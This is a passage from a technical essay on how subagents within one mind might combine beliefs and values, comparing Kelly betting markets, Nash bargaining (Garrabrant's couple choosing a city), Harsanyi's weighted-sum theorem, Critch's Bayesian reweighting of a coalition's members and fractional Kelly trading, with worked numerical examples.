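| Market with exponential utility | 0.29 | 146.20 and 53.80 | 81.14 and 118.86 |

Only the Kelly market follows Bayes' rule from equal starting weights. The bargain over expected log wealth also follows Bayes' rule, but from unequal weights, if we count the $2.20 as a change to the starting weights made before the bet. On this reading, A and B bargain over how much influence each starts with, and after that their influence changes with the evidence. But the payment depends on how much each stands to gain from this particular bet, so the starting weights would change with the question they were betting on. If B had given heads 40%, for example, it would have paid A nothing.

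## Does the equivalence hold over a series of decisions?

A mind that renegotiated before every bet, as A and B did over the $2.20, would keep changing its subagents' weights for reasons unrelated to how well they forecast. Kelly bettors avoid this problem because choosing the best stake for each bet gives them the best long-run plan. Nash bargainers can do better by agreeing on a whole plan at the start, but they may later want to abandon it.

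### Why the best single bets make up the best plan

Let $r_t$ be the factor by which a bettor's wealth grows on bet $t$. After $n$ bets,

$$\ln W_n=\ln W_0+\ln r_1+\ln r_2+\dots+\ln r_n.$$

Suppose A will bet on two flips. On the second, A's best stake is 20% of whatever it has by then, which adds 0.020 to its expected log wealth whether it has 120 dollars or 80. The second flip therefore doesn't change A's best stake on the first. The same reasoning applies to any series of bets, working backwards from the last. It also applies to A's possible selves, who agree on the same stakes whether they bargain once over both flips or again before each.

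Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, prove this for bettors who maximise expected log wealth, provided their stakes do not influence later events. The result holds whatever the probabilities, even when early bets carry information about later ones. For most other attitudes to risk, the proof requires an extra assumption that largely rules out such information.

For example, suppose a bettor considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and can bet only on heads, at even odds. A Kelly bettor stakes nothing on the first flip. If it lands heads, the chance of another heads rises to two-thirds, and the Kelly bettor stakes a third of their wealth.

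A bettor who values money by its square root would also stake nothing if there were only one flip. With two flips, however, this bettor stakes 5.3% of their fortune on the first. After heads they will stake 60%, which multiplies their expected utility by 1.054. After tails they won't bet. Money is therefore more useful to them after heads. With 14 flips to come, they stake 97.3% on the first. If they lose, they stake 11.7% of what remains on the second, although they now think the odds are two to one against them.

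This bettor is consistent and will carry out the plan, but has to consider all the later bets before choosing the first. A Kelly bettor doesn't have to, because the gains from later bets add to log wealth instead of multiplying it.

### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who together form one agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit the story, with each spouse getting zero if they cannot agree.

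| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple choose Boston. If the offer comes, they will go to California. But before they know whether it will come, they need to decide where to live if it doesn't.

| Plan | Bob expects | Alice expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
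| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3.40 | 0.60 | 2.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.24 | 0.68 | 2.20 |

The possibility of California has reversed their choice between the other two cities. Boston is worth 0.8 more than Atlanta to Bob and 0.4 less to Alice, but the Nash product measures these differences relative to what each person already expects. Without California, Bob expects at most 1, so his gain of 0.8 is large. With an 80% chance of California, he expects more than 3 under either plan, so the same gain matters much less. Alice's expectations have hardly changed, so her loss matters about as much as before.

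The couple's choice of fallback also depends on how likely the offer is. If the chance is less than about 7%, they would still choose Boston, and if it is more than about 39%, they would choose Atlanta. In between, they would do best to draw lots between the two cities.

This breaks the independence axiom, which says that if someone prefers Boston to Atlanta, they must still prefer it after an 80% chance of California is mixed into both options. It is one of the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Garrabrant accepts that the couple violate the axiom, but rejects the axiom itself.

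Kelly betting on its own does not require this. Garrabrant points out that a Kelly bettor maximises the expectation of a utility function, the logarithm of wealth, and so can satisfy the axioms. (There is an exception for ruin. Its logarithm is minus infinity, so no prize would make up for even a tiny chance of it, and this breaks a separate axiom, continuity.)

The difference is the one that separated the Kelly market from the racetrack. If the couple took logarithms before averaging, they would maximise

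$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u_i]\qquad\text{rather than}\qquad\sum_i w_i\ln\mathbb{E}[u_i].$$

In the first sum, California adds the same separate term to both plans, so that term cancels and they choose Boston either way. In the second sum, the logarithm of the Nash product, California stays inside the logarithm with the fallback, so it affects how much the fallback matters.

One way to rescue the axiom is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after missing out on California" could count as a different outcome from "Atlanta", and the couple could then value it more highly. But they would choose Boston after missing out on a 5% chance, so the outcomes would have to include the odds as well. If people can redefine outcomes like this, the axiom rules out very little.

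### What if the offer falls through?

Suppose the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, and then Bob does not get the job. If they bargain again, they will prefer Boston and should be willing to pay a penny to change the plan, even though they could have made Boston the fallback at the start for free. The usual argument for the independence axiom is that violating it exposes an agent to sure losses like this one.

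Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to pay. They chose Atlanta because Bob had so much to gain in the worlds where he got the job, and they still care about those worlds after learning that they aren't in one. In another version of the story, they accept the job without discussing a fallback, and the employer then withdraws the offer. Garrabrant thinks they might still move to Atlanta, because they would have agreed to that if they had discussed it.

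*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes the couple's behaviour as wise but points out that it requires the agent to keep track of the plan it is carrying out. Two couples facing the same choice may therefore decide differently because of how they got there. Discovering a new option can also reverse a preference between two old ones.

Economists had already studied agents that behave this way. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. To either person, the health is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The product of their expected utilities is highest if they flip a coin for the health and take one unit of money each. Each person's expected utility is then 7.

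After the flip, the winner has 12 under this plan and the loser has 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser both units of money would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, a product of 30, so they would change the plan if they renegotiated. If both know from the start that this will happen, each expects 6.5 instead of 7, so bargaining at each step makes both worse off.

This problem is not limited to Nash bargaining. Ex-ante prioritarianism, a view in ethics, gives priority to people with worse prospects by applying a concave function to each person's expected well-being and then adding up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the ranking is the same as that of a Nash product with equal weights and a fallback of zero. Critics object that following this view can lead to a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected well-being. This happens with any strictly concave function,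 because maximizing the sum sometimes means accepting less total well-being to make people more equal, even when a coin flip has already given them equal prospects.

Epstein and Segal avoid the problem as Garrabrant does, by requiring the group to honour its earlier plan. They also work out how its objective must change after the flip. For Alice and Bob, the same method means that once the offer has fallen through, they should maximise

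$$(3.2+0.2\,u_{\text{Bob}})(0.48+0.2\,u_{\text{Alice}}),$$

which gives the same choice as maximising $(16+u_{\text{Bob}})(2.4+u_{\text{Alice}})$. Atlanta scores 55.1 and Boston scores 51. The couple treat Bob as though he already had 16 units and Alice as though she had 2.4, because of the California life that they didn't get.

This is consistent, but it can be hard to defend when they have to act on it. In the example with health and money, keeping to the plan means giving a unit of money to someone who has just won the health, while the other person has almost nothing. Someone who cares about helping the worse off might wonder why a coin toss that is already over should still matter.

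The rule also needs a starting date. If Bob narrowly missed a wonderful job ten years ago, the couple might owe Alice something now, but only if they were already bargaining then. John Harsanyi, the economist who made the best-known case against this kind of fairness, asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their talents. Epstein and Segal answer that their rule takes nature's lotteries into account too, but they leave open when to start counting and what weights to use. A mind has no obvious date on which its subagents first agreed.

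### The case for a weighted sum

By Harsanyi's theorem, as Epstein and Segal state it, a group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities if the group and the individuals all satisfy the expected utility axioms, including independence, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is. This is because mixing two lotteries moves everyone's expected utility along a straight line. If the group's utility depends only on theirs and must also move along a straight line, it can only be a weighted sum, apart from a constant.

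A couple who maximised a weighted sum would choose Boston if Alice's weight were less than twice Bob's, and Atlanta if it were more. The chance of California would not affect their choice.

The usual objection comes from Peter Diamond. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, a coin flip seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. An equally weighted sum ranks these options equally, while the Nash product ranks the coin flip higher. Epstein and Segal therefore replace the independence axiom with two conditions. When the group is indifferent between two options about which its members disagree, it should prefer a coin flip between them to either one. It should also be indifferent between a lottery that gives them probabilities of one-third and two-thirds and one that reverses those probabilities.

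Together with their other conditions, this means the group's objective must be quadratic in the members' utilities. The product of two people's utilities is quadratic, so a bargain between two people with equal weights meets the conditions. A product of three utilities is cubic, so the same defence does not apply to a mind with three subagents.

Another argument for the sum concerns timing. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a rule that never wastes anything must maximise a weighted sum if it satisfies a linearity condition. In effect, linearity means that the group gets the same result whether it decides before or after the uncertainty resolves. Alice and Bob get different results. If they settle the fallback in advance, Alice expects 0.68 and Bob 3.24. If they wait until they know about the job, she expects 0.60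 and he expects 3.40, so Alice should want to settle it in advance and Bob should want to wait.

The Nash bargain also fails the weaker requirement that nobody loses by settling early. Myerson shows that a rule satisfying both this requirement and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, or egalitarian.

### Could the couple simply merge?

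Readers of the essays about subagents have raised a geometric version of the argument for a weighted sum. If two agents merge into one, they should pick a plan such that no other plan is better for one of them without being worse for the other. Since they can use lotteries, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. For any such plan, a straight line touches the set at the plan's pair of utilities without cutting through the set, and the slope of the line gives weights for which the plan maximises the weighted sum. The merged agent can therefore be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

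For a Nash bargain between equally weighted parties, these weights are one divided by each party's expected utility. With an 80% chance of California, they are $1/3.24$ for Bob and $1/0.68$ for Alice. The merged agent therefore adds 4.76 times Alice's utility to Bob's, which gives 6.86 for California, 4.96 for Atlanta and 3.86 for Boston. If the offer falls through, the agent moves to Atlanta without having to remember the offer.

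Without the offer, Alice's weight would have been only 1.67 times Bob's, and the merged agent would have chosen Boston. So the merged agent violates independence only because the weights come from a bargain that depends on the couple's prospects. The couple can satisfy the axiom for as long as they keep the weights fixed. I think the most useful way to combine the two views is to set the weights once by maximizing the Nash product, then make later decisions by maximizing the weighted sum. But this leaves open when the bargain should take place.

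Side payments would remove the conflict in another way. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. If they miss out on California, they can move to Boston and Bob can give her 0.6, which leaves him with 0.4 and her with 1.2. Both do better than in Atlanta, where he gets 0.2 and she gets 1. With such transfers, the couple should always choose the city with the higher total and bargain only over the size of the transfer. Garrabrant agrees, but made the decision a big one so that Bob could not easily compensate Alice. Transfers between subagents might be harder still, because it is not clear what they would transfer.

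If the frontier is flat, the merged agent may need a coin flip. For example, when two parties each want as much cake as possible, every division gives the same total, so a merged agent with equal weights is indifferent between them. The parties could agree to flip a coin and then become an agent that serves only the winner.

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the log pools paper with Lee and Kondor, notes that the loser of that flip would have good reason to break the agreement. An outsider could also easily influence a merged agent that didn't care who got the cake. If the outsider offered a small discount whenever one party ate, the other would get nothing. Ngo adds that agents can often learn each other's utilities only by asking, which makes lying tempting.

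If the couple had fixed Alice's weight at 4.76 times Bob's before hearing his utilities, he could get Boston as the fallback by tripling all the utilities he reports. Tripling them wouldn't help him under the Nash product, because rescaling a party's utility doesn't change the bargain. But he could still get Boston by pretending that California was worth only 1.2 to him, because the product would then be 0.696 for the plan with Boston and 0.680 for the plan with Atlanta.

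The point about broken promises also applies to Garrabrant's couple. After losing the offer, Bob would get 1 in Boston and only 0.2 in Atlanta, so he has a strong reason to reopen the discussion. Ngo concludes that agents should look for procedures that reward honesty and keeping to the agreement. The couple doesn't have such a procedure if it relies on Bob to stick to what he would have agreed to last month.

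Harsanyi's theorem has a more serious limitation for A and B, because they disagree about the coin, whereas Alice and Bob agree that the chance of the offer is 80%. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to Savage's theory, where each person has their own probabilities. They see this as a challenge to using the theorem for any purpose, since economists regard Savage's framework as standard.

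Suppose that A and B care only about their own expected winnings, and that both expect to gain from a one-dollar bet at even odds, with A taking heads and B taking tails. A merged agent that values a dollar equally in either one's hands is indifferent to this bet, whatever probability it gives to heads, because the bet only moves a dollar from one to the other. To do better by both, the agent would have to give their winnings weights that depend on how the coin lands, as in a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch.

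### When winnings add up

Kelly's result depends on wealth multiplying from one bet to the next. One reader of Garrabrant's essays asked what happens when winnings only add up. An agent faces a series of fair coin flips. Before each flip, it chooses either a bet that pays two dollars on heads or one that pays one dollar on tails. An agent that maximised its expected winnings would always choose heads, which is worth a dollar on average, compared with 50 cents for tails.

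Suppose the agent can divide each choice, putting a share $h$ on heads. With one flip, the possible self who sees heads gets $2h$ dollars and the one who sees tails gets $1-h$. The product of these payoffs is highest at $h=1/2$, so the two selves split the choice evenly. With two flips there are four equally likely sequences, and a self who sees one head and one tail gets $2h+(1-h)=1+h$ dollars.

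The reader proposed that each sequence should control a quarter of the decision. The heads-then-tails self would choose heads first and tails second, and the tails-then-heads self would do the reverse. Either plan would give one of these two selves $3 and the other nothing, or $1.50 on average. If both chose heads twice, each would get $2 for certain. They therefore join the self who expects two heads, so the agent puts 75% on heads.

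The reader calls this the Nash bargain. But the product of all four selves' winnings is

$$4h\,(1+h)^2\,\cdot 2(1-h),$$

and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$1+h-4h^2=0,$$

so $h=(1+\sqrt{17})/8$, or about 64%.

| Sequence | Separate control, 50% heads | Nash product, 64% heads | Coalitions, 75% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | $2.00 | $2.56 | $3.00 |
| One head, one tail (each order) | $1.50 | $1.64 | $1.75 |
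| Two tails | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.50 |

The answers differ because the coalition never negotiates with the self who sees two tails. That self gets a dollar under separate control but only 50 cents once the others form the coalition. If all four bargained with separate control as their fallback, it would veto any move towards heads. The 64% comes from setting the fallback at zero, so the choice of fallback again decides the result.

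The figure also assumes that the agent fixes both choices in advance. If the second choice can depend on the first flip, the best plan puts two-thirds on heads at first, then five-sixths after heads or seven-twelfths after tails. All three differ from the even split that is best for a single flip. The agent can still carry out this plan consistently if it keeps counting its past winnings, but unlike a Kelly bettor it has to look ahead.

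As the number of flips grows, both methods move towards always choosing heads. A self does better from all heads than from all tails if more than a third of its flips land heads, which is true of nearly every self in a long series. The coalition method's share on heads rises unevenly and is 75% for two flips, 69% for four, 81% for five and 83% for ten. With ten flips, the Nash product puts about 99.7% on heads if the share is the same on every flip. The Nash share never reaches 100%, because that would leave the self who sees only tails with no money.

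The same thing happens to Kelly's gambler who cannot reinvest the winnings. If the gambler's possible selves bargain over a single week, they stake only 20 cents of the weekly dollar. If they bargain over the total winnings for a year, they stake all but a tiny fraction of it every week, which is almost exactly what Kelly recommended.

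## Would a self-interested subagent bet its influence by the Kelly rule?

Fixed weights on their utilities do not serve A and B well, because they disagree about the coin. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a joint plan must look like in that case. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. Any such plan maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each worked out from that member's own beliefs. We can split the sum according to what the group might observe:

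$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i]=\sum_o\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o)\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i\mid o].$$

The group can decide separately what to do after each observation $o$, so after seeing $o$ it should maximise the inner sum, in which member $i$'s weight is $w_iP_i(o)$. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the same weights as Bayes' rule. If the members share the same beliefs, the factors $P_i(o)$ are equal and the rescaled weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result as the version of Harsanyi's theorem that still holds when beliefs differ.

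In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between its two owners. A whole cake is worth 30 to either owner, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. One owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whichever owner predicted the colour, each expects 27. A robot that gives the owners' interests fixed weights cannot carry out that plan, because the weights would be the same whatever colour it saw.

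Suppose A and B are in such a coalition, a group of subagents that follows one agreed plan, and each starts with half the weight. A's weight becomes 6/7 after heads and 4/13 after tails, the same as A's share of the money in the Kelly market. A and B therefore seem to have bet their influence by the Kelly rule.

### A bet that A would refuse

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, found this strange. The LessWrong essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the best reasons for using the Kelly rule all depend on the bettor valuing wealth logarithmically. If that is right, a selfish subagent should bet its weight by the Kelly rule only if its utility is logarithmic in its weight. There is usually no reason to expect this, because small changes in weight often make no difference to what the coalition does, until a slightly larger change reverses the decision.

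For example, suppose the agent can spend a free year either writing a novel, which A wants, or training for a marathon, which B wants. It will choose after the coin lands. Each subagent gets 1 if the agent chooses its project and 0 otherwise, so the coalition chooses the project of the subagent with more than half the weight. A starts with 60% of the weight and B with 40%.

If the weights stay fixed, the agent writes the novel whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the weights are updated by Bayes' rule, A's weight rises to 90% after heads and falls to 40% after tails.

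| Rule for the weights | After heads | After tails | A expects | B expects | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60% and 40% | Novel | Novel | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bayes' rule | Novel | Marathon | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

A selfish A would refuse this bet. It already gets its way, so the extra weight after heads is useless to it, while the loss of weight after tails would make it lose the whole year. If A's utility were the logarithm of its weight, it would accept, because the bet would raise its expected utility from −0.51 to −0.43.

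If A had started with 80% of the weight, it would still have had 64% after tails, so it would not have cared whether the bet took place. B, starting with 40%, does care about winning, but not about the exact size of the bet, because just over half the weight after tails is as good for B as the 60% that Bayes' rule would give it. The Kelly rule ignores whether a subagent has more than half the weight, which is what a selfish subagent should care about most.

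### Whom the bets serve

Demski answers that the members place these bets for the good of the coalition. With weights of 60% and 40%, the plan in the second row has the higher weighted sum. It lets each subagent choose the project in the case it considers more likely. The coalition gains from the bet even though A does not.

Even an altruist can have a reason to bet, because a group can lose by not betting, although betting seems like something people do to gain at one another's expense. For example, if the two owners of the robot start with equal weights and keep them fixed, they split the cake and each expects 7 less than they could have had. Both would therefore accept the bet out of self-interest. If half a cake were worth more than 27, each would prefer to split it, and the shifting weights would also lead the robot to split it, since 0.9 × 30 is 27.

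The case of the novel and the marathon is less clear. Always writing the novel is also Pareto optimal, since any other plan is worse for A. The coalition would follow that plan if A's starting weight were above 9/13, or about 69%, so by refusing the bet, A is in effect asking for a larger starting weight. Critch's theorem does not determine whether A should have it. As Critch points out, a plan that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, and the theorem does not account for what each party could get by walking away.

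There are two ways to understand the weights. If A owns its 60% and can decide whether to stake it, Demski's puzzle stands, and A will keep its weight out of the bet. If the 60% describes a plan that A and B have already agreed on, A has no later bet to refuse. A's selfish interests then affect the original bargain, including the starting weights, and the weights afterwards change by Bayes' rule. This second reading fits the theorem better, but it requires A to keep the agreement after tails, when A would rather write the novel.

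### Weight as an exchange rate

Demski adds that weight is not much like money. A subagent uses up money by spending it, but it doesn't use up any weight when the coalition makes a decision. Weight works more like an exchange rate. When A has 60% of the weight and B has 40%, the coalition will give up two units of A's utility for anything more than three units of B's. After heads, it will give up one unit of A's only for more than nine of B's. After tails, it will give up three units of A's for anything more than two of B's.

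This also explains why B keeps some weight after losing. The 10% it has after heads reflects how likely it thought heads was, and so how much it was willing to risk in that case. This weight doesn't change the decision in the example, but it would if the decision were far more important to B than to A. If the marathon were worth 10 to B and the novel still 1 to A, the coalition would choose the marathon even after heads.

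The difference between weight and money is easiest to see when A and B divide 200 dollars. Let $c_i$ be the dollars that subagent $i$ gets after heads, and $u_i'(c_i)$ its marginal utility, the value to it of one more dollar. If the division is efficient, moving a dollar between them cannot raise the weighted sum, so

$$w_A\,p_A\,u_A'(c_A)=w_B\,p_B\,u_B'(c_B).$$

The reciprocals of their marginal utilities are therefore in the ratio $w_Ap_A$ to $w_Bp_B$, the ratio given by Bayes' rule. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, use these reciprocals to define a market's consensus belief because they follow Bayes' rule whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. The traders' money follows Bayes' rule only when it is proportional to the reciprocal of marginal utility, as it is for logarithmic utility.

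Here is the money after heads if A and B have equal starting weights and value money in the same way:

| Utility of $c$ dollars | A's weight to B's | A's money | B's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 6 to 1 | 200.00 | 0 |
| $\sqrt c$ | 6 to 1 | 194.59 | 5.41 |
| $\ln c$ | 6 to 1 | 171.43 | 28.57 |
| $-1/c$ | 6 to 1 | 142.02 | 57.98 |

The first row has the same kind of tipping point as the novel and the marathon, because when A and B value money in proportion to the amount, the coalition gives everything to whichever of them has the higher weight after the flip.

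In the logarithmic row, each subagent's share of the money equals its weight, so its utility is the logarithm of its weight plus a constant. A selfish subagent would therefore choose the Kelly bet in this case. A theory of subagents that trade influence for their own benefit would need some reason to think that real cases are like this one. Many small decisions with varied stakes might smooth out the tipping points, but the resulting utility function need not be logarithmic.

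### Staking less than the Kelly amount

Many gamblers and investors who know the Kelly rule deliberately stake less than it recommends, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing too much or because they do not fully trust their own probabilities. In fractional Kelly betting, they stake a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount. For a bettor who thinks heads underpriced, this is

$$\lambda\,\frac{p-m}{1-m}=\frac{p'-m}{1-m},\qquad p'=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)m.$$

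The two sides are equal because $p'-m$ is $\lambda(p-m)$. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a fractional Kelly bettor behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is an average of their own opinion and the market price. We therefore can't tell from the bets alone whether a bettor is being cautious or giving weight to other people's opinions.

They also give a Bayesian reason to choose a particular fraction. Suppose a bettor's opinion rests on 20 earlier flips, and the bettor thinks the market price reflects 80 other flips. Under a standard form of prior belief, the bettor should give their own opinion 20% of the weight and the price 80%, so $\lambda$ is 0.2.

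If A and B both bet half the Kelly amount, the price stays at 35 cents because their bets still match. A bets as if heads had a 47.5% chance, and B as if it had a 22.5% chance. After heads, A has $135.71 and B has $64.29, so A is about 2.1 times as rich as B, compared with 6 times under full Kelly betting. The next price is 43.9 cents instead of 52.9 cents.

If only B halved its bets, the price on the first flip would be 43.3 cents. In general, the price is an average of the subagents' beliefs, each weighted by the subagent's wealth times the fraction of the full Kelly bet it makes, so a cautious subagent has less influence on the price than a bolder one with the same wealth.

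Fractional bets also make the order of events matter, with the more recent flip counting for more. With half-Kelly bets, heads followed by tails leaves A with 58.1% of the money, while tails followed by heads leaves it with 60.3%. Bayes' rule would give A 72.7% in either order.

Beygelzimer and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave the 100 traders in their simulation a fraction of 0.2. The observed frequency settled towards the true probability of one half, but the price kept swinging. It closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each event counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so that an event loses half its influence in about 17 rounds. (They chose the 0.96 by hand to fit the data.)

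After 150 rounds, the event had happened 69 times, and wealth was spread much more evenly among the traders than Bayes' rule would imply. No distribution that a Bayesian would reach after seeing fewer rounds matched the wealth exactly.

A trader can also learn what fraction of the full Kelly bet to make. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that traders treat their own opinion and the market price as two forecasts, and give more weight to whichever predicts better. A trader who starts with equal weights can lose at most half their wealth, because the half assigned to the market price is never bet.

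### When the less accurate trader survives

Under full Kelly betting, the trader whose belief has the lowest expected log loss eventually gets all the money. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues study what happens when no trader's belief is correct. In the main example, one trader thinks an event has a 30% chance and the other thinks 80%, while the true chance is 60%. If both bet the full Kelly amount, the second trader ends up with all the money and the price settles at 80 cents. If they each bet a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive and the price averages about 60 cents.

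Suppose the 80% trader has nearly all the money, so the price is close to 80 cents. Tickets against the event are cheap, and the 30% trader is right to buy them but can easily buy too many. With full Kelly bets, the 30% trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.375 when the event happens and by 3.5 when it doesn't. Over many rounds, that wealth shrinks by about 8% per round. With a fifth of the Kelly bet, the multipliers are 0.875 and 1.5, and the wealth grows by about 9% per round. As the 30% trader grows richer, the price moves back towards the true probability.

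The same reasoning applies to A and B when the coin is fair, where full Kelly betting eventually ruins B. When A has nearly all the money, B bets as if heads had a chance of $0.6-0.5\lambda$. A's 60% is ten points too high, so B gains on A if the chance it bets on is less than ten points too low. That chance must therefore be above 40%, which requires $\lambda < 0.4$. If both stake less than 40% of the Kelly amount, neither can drive the other out. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the average price approaches 50 cents and B's average share of the money approaches a fifth.

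A selfish subagent that mainly wants to avoid losing its influence for good has a reason to bet less than the Kelly rule recommends. But Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) prove in *Far from the Madding Crowd* that two fractional Kelly traders can both survive only if one belief is too high and the other too low. If both are wrong in the same direction, the trader closer to the truth ends up with everything, however small the bets.

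They are less impressed with the resulting prices than Kets and colleagues were. When both traders survive, the price never settles, and over time it comes arbitrarily close to each trader's belief. They repeated the simulation in a million independent runs, with bets of a hundredth of the Kelly amount, and found that even the average price usually differs slightly from the truth. They also show that this error vanishes as the fraction approaches zero, as Kets and colleagues had conjectured. But such small bets imply far more risk aversion than experiments find in people. At a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, which they consider realistic, the error is much larger.

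In one case the average price is even further from the true probability than one of the traders' beliefs. The true probability is 20%, and the two traders believe 10% and 32% and stake 96% of the Kelly amount. Both survive, but the average price is about 31.9 cents. Measured by expected log loss instead of distance, the average price does better than either trader's belief, and Bottazzi and Giachini prove that this holds whenever both survive.

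Dindo and Massari study traders who plan their spending over time and whose beliefs lean towards the market consensus. If the traders have logarithmic utility, their portfolios are those of fractional Kelly bettors. In their example the true probability is 50%, and two traders believe 40% and 70%. The results depend on how much each trader relies on their own opinion:

| Weight the 40% trader gives their own opinion | Weight the 70% trader gives their own opinion | Who survives | Accuracy of the consensus |
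|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Both | Better than either opinion |
| 20% | 90% | Only the 40% trader | Same as the 40% opinion |
| 100% | 20% | Both | Same as the 40% opinion |

In the last row both traders survive, but this does not improve the consensus. A trader who ignores the consensus can survive only if it is no more accurate than they are. The market can be more accurate than its best trader only if the traders err in opposite directions and the best one gives some weight to the others' opinions.

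Dindo and Massari also prove that the consensus becomes almost exactly right if traders with beliefs on both sides of the truth give almost all their weight to the consensus and a little to their own opinions. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the traders' belief that the market is accurate makes it accurate.

Bottazzi and Giachini give an example in which a trader who makes up a substantial part of the market replaces its own belief with the last price. If A did this, the price would drift down to B's 10 cents and stay there, even if A's original 60% had been exactly right. But in every case they tried, a trader too small to affect the price made money by copying it.

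### Is it a fault to depart from Bayes' rule?

If one of the subagents is right, departing from Bayes' rule only causes delay and noise. Suppose heads really has a 60% chance. A will eventually take over, whatever fraction of the Kelly amount they both stake. But if they start with equal wealth and stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, A gains on B almost seven times more slowly than if they stake the full amount. Similarly, in the simulation with 100 traders, beliefs covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so some traders were close to the truth, and the market would have done better if wealth had been concentrated among them.

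If every subagent is wrong, Bayes' rule moves the weight to the least inaccurate one and discards the others, even if an average of their beliefs would have been better. Fractional betting still allows such an average. Like the small tax on rich bettors, it can also help when the world changes.

Full Kelly betting will find the right price for a fair coin if the market includes a subagent who gives heads 50%, so a Bayesian could blame the list of hypotheses. But a mind may not know which subagent it lacks. Smaller bets give rough protection against that ignorance, though they slow learning when one of the subagents was right all along.

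The insurance also takes a long time to work. Kets and colleagues ran each market for 100,000 rounds, and Dindo and Massari note that a market whose members rely heavily on the consensus may take a long time to approach the truth. A mind that faces the same kind of question only a few dozen times cannot count on reaching these long-run averages, and its starting weights may matter more than the choice between full and fractional bets.

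### Reporting beliefs instead of betting on them

An agent could try to avoid all these difficulties by averaging the beliefs its subagents report, but they may not report honestly, even if they all want the same thing for the agent. Chambers and colleagues analyse a group that values its common fund logarithmically and divides it among outcomes according to the plain average of its members' reports. Each member knows the others' beliefs and wants the average to match its own.

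If A and B honestly report 60% and 10%, the agent puts 35% of the fund on heads. A wants 60% on heads, which would require it to report 110% if B reports 10%, so it reports 100%. B wants 10% on heads, and the closest it can get once A has reported 100% is to report 0%. Neither can then do better by changing its report. The agent puts half the fund on heads and half on tails, as it would if neither subagent knew anything about the coin.

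These reports match A's and B's bets at the racetrack, where the price of heads was also 50 cents. Chambers and colleagues prove that reports and bets always match in equilibrium when members have equal influence on the average. Each member's report for an outcome is the fraction of its budget that it would bet on that outcome in a parimutuel market where bettors care only about expected winnings. The average report is then the parimutuel price.

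The match also holds if A's true belief is 40%. A would then report 80% and B 0%, for an average of 40%. At the racetrack, A would put 80 of its 100 dollars on heads and the other 20 on tails, which gives the same 40 cents as before.

The members have the logarithmic utility of Kelly bettors, but they behave like risk-neutral bettors because a member loses nothing directly by making a false report. In a Kelly market, A would have to bet all its own money on heads to act as if it were certain, and it would lose everything if the coin landed tails. Here the fund is shared, so A can exaggerate to offset B's influence and still get a cautious division of the money.

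Exaggeration can leave A better off and B worse off. Suppose the fund is 200 dollars and the odds are even. With honest reports, the fund becomes 140 dollars after heads and 260 after tails. Its geometric expectation is then about 179 dollars by A's beliefs and about 244 by B's. With strategic reports, the fund stays at 200 dollars either way, which is more than A's figure and less than B's. B would gain if both could commit to honesty, but A would refuse.

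Updating the weights after each outcome would discourage this kind of exaggeration, since a subagent that reports 100% for heads loses all its weight after tails. But it also gives subagents a reason to hide disagreement. Critch lists dishonest reporting among the problems a workable version of the theorem would have to solve, and it can easily arise in the choice between the novel and the marathon. A starts with 60% of the weight and wants to keep more than half whichever way the coin lands. If B honestly reports 10% for heads, A can do this by reporting any figure between about 7% and 40%, instead of the 60% it believes. If B responds by reporting 0%, A can report 0% too. Their weights then never change, and the agent writes the novel every time.

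## Can bets settle disagreements about values?

Two subagents can agree about every fact that a bet could depend on and still want different things. A coin flip shows whose real belief about the coin was closer, even if A and B both misreported their beliefs, but no event can show in the same way whether the agent should want to write a novel or run a marathon. If the agent writes the novel and finds the work miserable, that counts against a forecast that writing would be fun, but not against wanting to have written a novel.

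A subagent's values also affect its bets about facts. How much it stakes on an outcome depends partly on how much influence it wants if that outcome occurs.

### Betting on what you care about

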